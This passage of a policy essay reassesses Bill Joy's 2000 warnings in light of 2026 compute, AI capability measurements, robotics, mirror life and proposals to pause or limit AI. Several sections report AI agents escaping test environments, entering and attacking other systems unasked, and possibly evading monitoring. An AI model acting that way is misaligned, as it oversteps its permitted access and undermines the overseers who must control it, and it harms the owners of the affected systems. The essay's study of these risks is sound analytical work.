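The laboratory trial is reassuring only to the extent that an attacker needs practical skill. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse takes only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. The trial's low completion rates are some evidence against this. But nine of the 153 beginners did finish, five of them without AI, and Joy was worried about rare individuals, not averages. However, the participants had a laboratory that someone else had paid for and stocked. So knowledge alone has not been enough so far, though Joy was right that it would become much easier to get.

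### Computing power

Joy's prediction of a millionfold gain in computing power by 2030 assumed a doubling every 18 months. The 320 months from April 2000 to December 2026 allow 17.8 doublings, so on his schedule computers should now be about 225,000 times as powerful as in 2000.

The comparison below uses a fast personal computer from 2000 as its baseline. It relies on manufacturers' figures for peak arithmetic speed, which real programs seldom reach.

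| Chip | Price | Precision | Operations per second | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Pentium III, 1 GHz (2000) | $990 | 32-bit | 4 billion | 1 |
| Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090, consumer graphics card (2025) | $1,999 | 32-bit | 105 trillion | 26,000 |
| Nvidia B200, data-center chip | About $30,000 to $40,000 | 32-bit | 75 trillion | 19,000 |
| The same chip | The same | 16-bit | 2.25 quadrillion | 560,000 |
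| The same chip | The same | 8-bit | 4.5 quadrillion | 1.1 million |

A more typical computer of 2000 ran at about 600 MHz, and using it as the baseline would raise every multiple by two thirds. A consumer chip doing the same kind of arithmetic would then have gained about 44,000-fold, which is still about three and a half years behind Joy's schedule. Measured against the faster machine, the chip is nearly five years behind.

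The data-center chip passes the million mark only at lower precision. A 32-bit number carries about seven significant digits and a 16-bit number about three. Three digits are too few for much of engineering, but neural networks, the learning systems behind current AI, work very well with rough numbers. Joy was concerned with machine intelligence, so it is fair to count the lower-precision figure. The comparison should also account for price, because the B200 costs 30 to 40 times as much as the Pentium did. Its 16-bit gain per dollar is roughly 14,000- to 19,000-fold.

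Joy was wrong about where the gain would come from. Molecular electronics never became an industry, and all of these chips are silicon, with transistors that manufacturers still print by lithography. His earlier worry about the physical limits of silicon was partly justified. Clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, and the clock of the graphics card in the table runs only 2.4 times as fast as the Pentium's. But the card performs 43,520 operations per clock cycle, while the Pentium performed four. This helps only with problems that split into many small calculations, such as training a neural network.

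Joy included robotics, and with it machine intelligence, among the technologies that would not need large facilities. He was wrong at least about building the most advanced AI models, which take many thousands of data-center chips to train.

### The intelligent robot

Joy did not foresee the method that turned computing power into machine intelligence, which was training neural networks on enormous amounts of data. But he was closer to right than the critics who thought machines could not learn in any significant way, or that society would never spend billions on the attempt.

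METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out the task length at which a model fails half the time. On METR's original chart, this length doubled about every four months, compared with the 18 months Joy expected for chips. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

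The models are weaker on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are serious gaps in a supposed replacement for human thought, although four years ago models were too weak for these tests to be worth running.

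Joy called it only a small step from an intelligent robot to one that makes evolved copies of itself. The nearest thing to this so far is AI that helps develop better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast (with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

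Physical robots are much further behind. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes robots that can do complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at anything outside their training. Researchers disagree about whether more data will fix this. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in January that no company building humanoid robots knew how to make them smart enough to be useful.

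Robotics shows signs of progress. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports results from the robot maker Figure, whose machines tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were new to them. They completed 56 percent of the trials, compared with 9 percent for a model that had not trained on the company's recordings of human behavior. These are Figure's own numbers, and the robots still failed nearly half the trials, but the results are hard to reconcile with the view that robots can only repeat what they have seen. Production is also growing. *What is a humanoid robot?* (Modern Robotics, 2026) cites an estimate that 16,500 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier.

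With about four years to go, Joy's 2030 date for an intelligent robot looks more plausible for the intelligence than for the robot's body. His worst guess about robotics seems to be that a robot species would then be only a "small step" away. Robots that reproduced would need mines, chip plants and factories that ran without people, and today's robots struggle with laundry. Software can copy itself easily, but Joy treated runaway copying on computer networks as a nuisance and did not consider that the intelligence might arrive as a program before it had a body.

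### Later verdicts on the essay

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader returned to Joy's argument in 2015, in *Why the Future Doesn’t Need Us—Revisited*. Nader put AI and autonomous weapons first and complained that Congress was ignoring them, having closed its Office of Technology Assessment two decades earlier. His emphasis on AI, seven years before ChatGPT, has held up well. His quotation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell has not. Russell had said that he knew of no large movement calling for regulation, because "we don't know how to write such regulation", but the European Union adopted a law on AI in 2024. Nader also followed Joy in treating the three technologies as interwoven, but AI has since advanced rapidly without assemblers.

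Pethokoukis, who favors faster technological progress, denied that Joy's essay was prescient and thought it showed how confident people were in 2000 that the technology boom would continue. The record on nanotechnology supports him. He wrote that gene editing seemed "more promising than scary", which is still a reasonable view of the medicine but doesn't account for what the novice trials have since found. His view of AI has held up least well. In April 2024 he thought AI had only recently become powerful enough to deserve a serious debate about whether the future would need us, and perhaps only about whether it would need us as workers. Less than three years later, AI was probably already speeding up the research that produces its successors.

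The science writer Philip Ball draws a warning from the same history in *Techno-pipe dreams*, an essay that first appeared in *Aeon*. He compares fears of superintelligent AI with the fear of gray goo in the late 1990s and urges readers not to fall for Silicon Valley's magical thinking a second time. He is right that nanotechnology was supposed to make the intelligent robots possible, and that AI did not seem to be getting very far in 2000. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody ever had an assembler to test, while METR can give an AI model a task and see whether it finishes. The failure of assemblers is a good reason to distrust confident dates, including Kurzweil's and Joy's, but it is little evidence about a technology that already works. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* draws a different lesson, that the grand image of nanotechnology collapsed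 while the actual work spread almost everywhere.

Nanotechnology may still matter to the most extreme forecasts. Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter* argues that Kurzweil's singularity, the moment around 2045 when machine intelligence passes ours and improves itself beyond prediction, requires Drexler's kind of nanotechnology to give the machines control over the physical world. If so, rapid progress in software isn't enough to support Kurzweil's forecast without similar progress in nanotechnology. Joy's own fear requires less, because the machines in the passage from Kaczynski gain control as people come to depend on their decisions, which requires neither assemblers nor bodies.

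## Relinquishment and the AI risk debate

The best evidence that Joy influenced the present debate comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei quotes Joy at length and takes a section title, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from Joy's essay. He adds in a footnote that he read Joy's essay when it came out and that it had "a profound impact". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reported that Amodei published his essay on January 26, 2026, and recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings.

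Amodei cites Joy in an argument about lone attackers. Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and Amodei thinks they seldom go together, because someone able to make a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. Exceptions include Kaczynski and the biodefense researcher Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks, but neither used a contagious agent. Amodei fears that AI will give a disturbed loner the skills of a virologist.

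This also corrects Joy's expectation that knowledge alone would be enough. Amodei points out that genomes are freely available but attackers have lacked practical know-how, which an AI model could supply by guiding someone through weeks or months of setbacks. The evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI might double or triple the chance of success, while Hong and colleagues could not establish any gain in their laboratory trial.

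Amodei calls Joy too pessimistic and considers broad relinquishment the wrong answer. Yudkowsky and McGinnis had also discussed the essay mainly to argue against relinquishment. This evidence suggests that Joy had a lasting influence on how people think about the misuse of biology, but much less on how they think about machines that make humans unnecessary.

### Resemblances

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the passage from Kaczynski that troubled Joy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society without any AI seizing power. Kaczynski had attributed this loss to dependence on the machines' decisions. They add that institutions serve people because they depend on people's labor, as well as their votes and spending. Once AI does the work, governments and companies can manage without workers, and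 people without wages have less power as consumers. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, so people could lose their influence even if nobody wanted that to happen.

In their worst case, which is very close to Moravec's, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. But they are less hopeful than Moravec about taxing the machines to support people, because a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens.

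The resemblance does not show that Kulveit and colleagues got the idea from Joy. He took it from Kaczynski and Moravec, while they draw on economists who study technology that replaces workers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, objects that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Joy assumed the same about the three technologies he wrote about. He was wrong about assemblers, but the assumption has held for AI so far.

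Kaczynski's other case, in which a tiny elite controls the machines, also has modern versions. Amodei worries about large actors seizing power and small ones causing destruction. He explains that both fears can be justified because seizing power requires being stronger than everyone else, while causing destruction requires little strength if attack is much easier than defense. This explanation connects Joy's two fears better than self-replication did.

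Joy and Amodei describe competition in similar terms. Joy quoted Dyson on "the glitter of nuclear weapons", and Amodei calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization can hardly restrain it. The similar wording may be a coincidence, but both thought that money had become as hard to resist as war was in the 1940s.

Joy also warned that ideas can't be withdrawn once they are released, because people can copy them freely and, unlike uranium, they don't have to be mined. The 1918 influenza genome supports his point, since he and Kurzweil condemned its publication and it is now too late to control that knowledge. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers of synthetic genes filled an order containing the virus's sequence. He wants the law to require suppliers to screen their orders, which would control the genetic material.

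AI fits Joy's description less well. Amodei says the formula for building powerful models is "incredibly simple", but using it takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which governments can refuse to export. To that extent AI is more like uranium than Joy expected, although anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it.

Joy wanted scientists to blow the whistle, and wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop his own work on software if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous. Some people in AI companies now act on similar views. An Anthropic employee quit over safety concerns days before the company's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei has made a promise much like Joy's, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could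 build AI safely. A company with investors will probably find such a promise harder to keep than a single engineer would.

### What the essay lacked

Joy hardly considered whether engineers could make an intelligent machine pursue the goals they intended, a question now called the alignment problem. He mentioned Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots in a footnote, cited Moravec's idea of passing laws to make the robot industries "nice", and treated robots that escape their ethical constraints as a familiar science fiction plot. He proposed no research on how to keep robots within such constraints. This is understandable, because there was no intelligent machine to experiment on in 2000.

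Researchers now have such machines. Amodei describes training models on a written statement of values, studying the calculations inside them, and monitoring what they do in use. These methods are imperfect, but they change the argument about stopping. Joy valued relinquishment because it would avoid the danger. If alignment is a research problem, a delay is useful mainly because it gives people time for that research, which requires fairly capable models. For this reason, Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, and he compares studying the models of that time to learning human psychology from bacteria. Joy's remedy would have prevented the research along with the danger. But researchers will usually learn more from the next model than they did from the last, so a company could use this argument to justify never stopping.

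Joy also underestimated the danger on computer networks, where he thought runaway copying would be at worst a nuisance. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and entered other systems. These incidents did little harm, so they have not yet proved Joy wrong. But he was thinking of programs that only copy themselves, and an agent can also choose targets and change its methods. Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a guess, but even a much smaller attack would be more than a nuisance.

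### The Biological Weapons Convention

The United States gave up its biological weapons unilaterally in 1969. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention depended on other countries as well, but it provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its program after signing. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization with tens of thousands of employees, did much of the work. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. Defectors later described the program, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

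Joy wrote that relinquishment would need "a verification regime similar to that for biological weapons" on a much larger scale, but countries were still negotiating that regime when his essay appeared. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because inspections might expose confidential business information. Joy had predicted this conflict for his own proposal but did not notice that it might also defeat the biological weapons regime he used as a model. The Biological Weapons Convention also permits defensive research, which can look much like weapons work and calls for the same skills. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax attacks, worked in an American biodefense laboratory.

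Giving up biological weapons was still a good decision for the United States, even if the Soviet Union cheated, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and no interest in showing poorer countries how to make a cheap substitute. Joy's example therefore shows that a country can give up a weapon it doesn't need. It is much weaker evidence that countries will give up something they expect to make them rich and powerful, as many now expect of AI.

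### Mirror life

Scientists came closer to what Joy wanted in December 2024, when 38 of them warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror life. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like a glove, and enzymes fit only molecules with the correct handedness. A mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. Amodei explains that existing enzymes might be unable to break it down, so it could spread uncontrollably and, in the worst case, destroy all other life. This is much the same danger as gray goo, the scenario involving Drexler's artificial "bacteria", but mirror life would not depend on assemblers.

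A report published with the warning estimated that someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria in "the next one to few decades". Both the date and the harm are very uncertain. But one of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to make a mirror cell and gave up the work.

Agreement is relatively easy here because few laboratories have the skills to make mirror organisms and no industry depends on them. But the scientists did not want to stop research on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting medicines. At meetings in 2025, researchers broadly supported not creating mirror organisms but disagreed about which earlier steps to restrict. One contested step was making a mirror ribosome, which would produce a mirror cell's proteins. An inspector might recognize a living mirror bacterium but would find it harder to tell whether someone making the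 parts for medicine also meant to assemble a cell.

This is fine-grained relinquishment of the kind Kurzweil recommended, and scientists began it before anyone was hurt. No mirror organism is known to exist. However, the warning has no legal force. Creating one was probably years away, so nobody has yet had to stop when close to success, as Joy says the physicists at Los Alamos failed to do.

### Pauses and limits on AI

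AI is a harder case because many companies are already building it and expect to earn a great deal from it. Since 2023, proposals have ranged from pausing or prohibiting its development to the shared limits suggested by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president.

| Proposal | Who must agree | What outsiders could verify | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
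| Open letter, March 2023: pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | All AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories refused | Signers wanted a verifiable pause but gave no method | No leading laboratory paused in response |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025: prohibit its development until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | Every government whose companies could build it | No method given | Leading companies kept developing more capable AI |
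| Amodei's plan, September 2026: slow down so that safety work can keep up | Anthropic alone for outside evaluators; other companies and governments for the rest | Safety practices, through evaluators working inside the company | Evaluators had begun work at Anthropic |
| Altman and Brockman's limits, November 2026: show adequate safeguards before passing each level of capability | The leading AI companies | Possibly scores for how well models predict text | No agreed limit |

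The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, organized both the letter and the statement. Elon Musk signed the letter and started an AI company the same year. The 2025 statement is closer to Joy's proposal because it calls for a prohibition, while the letter asked for a pause of a few months. But the statement includes conditions for lifting the ban, and it covers only superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. This narrower scope makes the ban easier to defend, but it also makes it harder to enforce, because nobody can be sure beforehand which model will be superintelligent.

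In January 2026, Amodei still called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because other companies or authoritarian states would build it anyway. By September, Amodei had changed position and wanted companies to slow down, because AI was speeding up the development of AI and agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Amodei still rejected relinquishment. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI could improve itself. By then the White House had advocated similar steps and was setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

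Outside evaluators partly answer the critics who said nobody could verify restrictions. They would have access like an employee's, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they track what share of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

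But the arrangement has already run into the trade-secret problem that Joy foresaw. Anthropic told METR that it redacted METR's November assessment to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Joy wanted openness so that inspectors could verify relinquishment, but he also wanted some knowledge kept out of circulation. Those aims conflict here, because publishing the evidence might accelerate the race that the evaluators are supposed to help slow. METR did have the right to tell readers whether important findings depended on redacted material that they couldn't check.

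OpenAI's proposal relies more on measurement. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using a common measure called perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). As a language model reads text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. If it assigned probabilities p₁ to p_N to the pieces that actually came next, its loss is L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of eight means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit would bar companies from going below a set number until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

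A week later, Altman and Brockman made this part of a broader plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They treated human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it surpasses people, and wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control. This is relinquishment as a last resort, and it comes from people who are trying to build superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. However, by OpenAI's own account, the escape of an agent in September led the company to suspend both training and tests of its strongest models, which hurt its competitive position. So a company can pause on its own for a while, at least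 after an alarming incident.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to relying on perplexity, which reflects only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that perplexity does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 compared with 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model first.

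Kaplan also argues that companies could cheat by training a model in a way that worsens its loss without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make the same point with the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would presumably be bad at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan's more worrying objection is that a limit would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also reports Anthropic's objection that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

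These are good reasons not to use perplexity alone, but weaker reasons to reject limits altogether. Pachocki had himself listed perplexity's failure to capture the effects of later training as a problem. Larsen and colleagues think that even a simple perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing down. Kaplan would also track what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Those measures relate more directly to the danger, but companies could more easily dispute the results.

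Antitrust law may prevent companies from making such an agreement even if they want one. On September 18, 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to permit safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit does not prove that the companies broke the law, but the risk of litigation gives them a reason to avoid the coordination that a limit requires.

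Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to industry agreements for another reason. Karpf agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Legislation would partly meet both objections, since elected officials would set the limits and companies would not have to negotiate them with one another. But an American law could not bind Chinese laboratories, and Amodei's plan depends on governments reaching a verifiable agreement with China.
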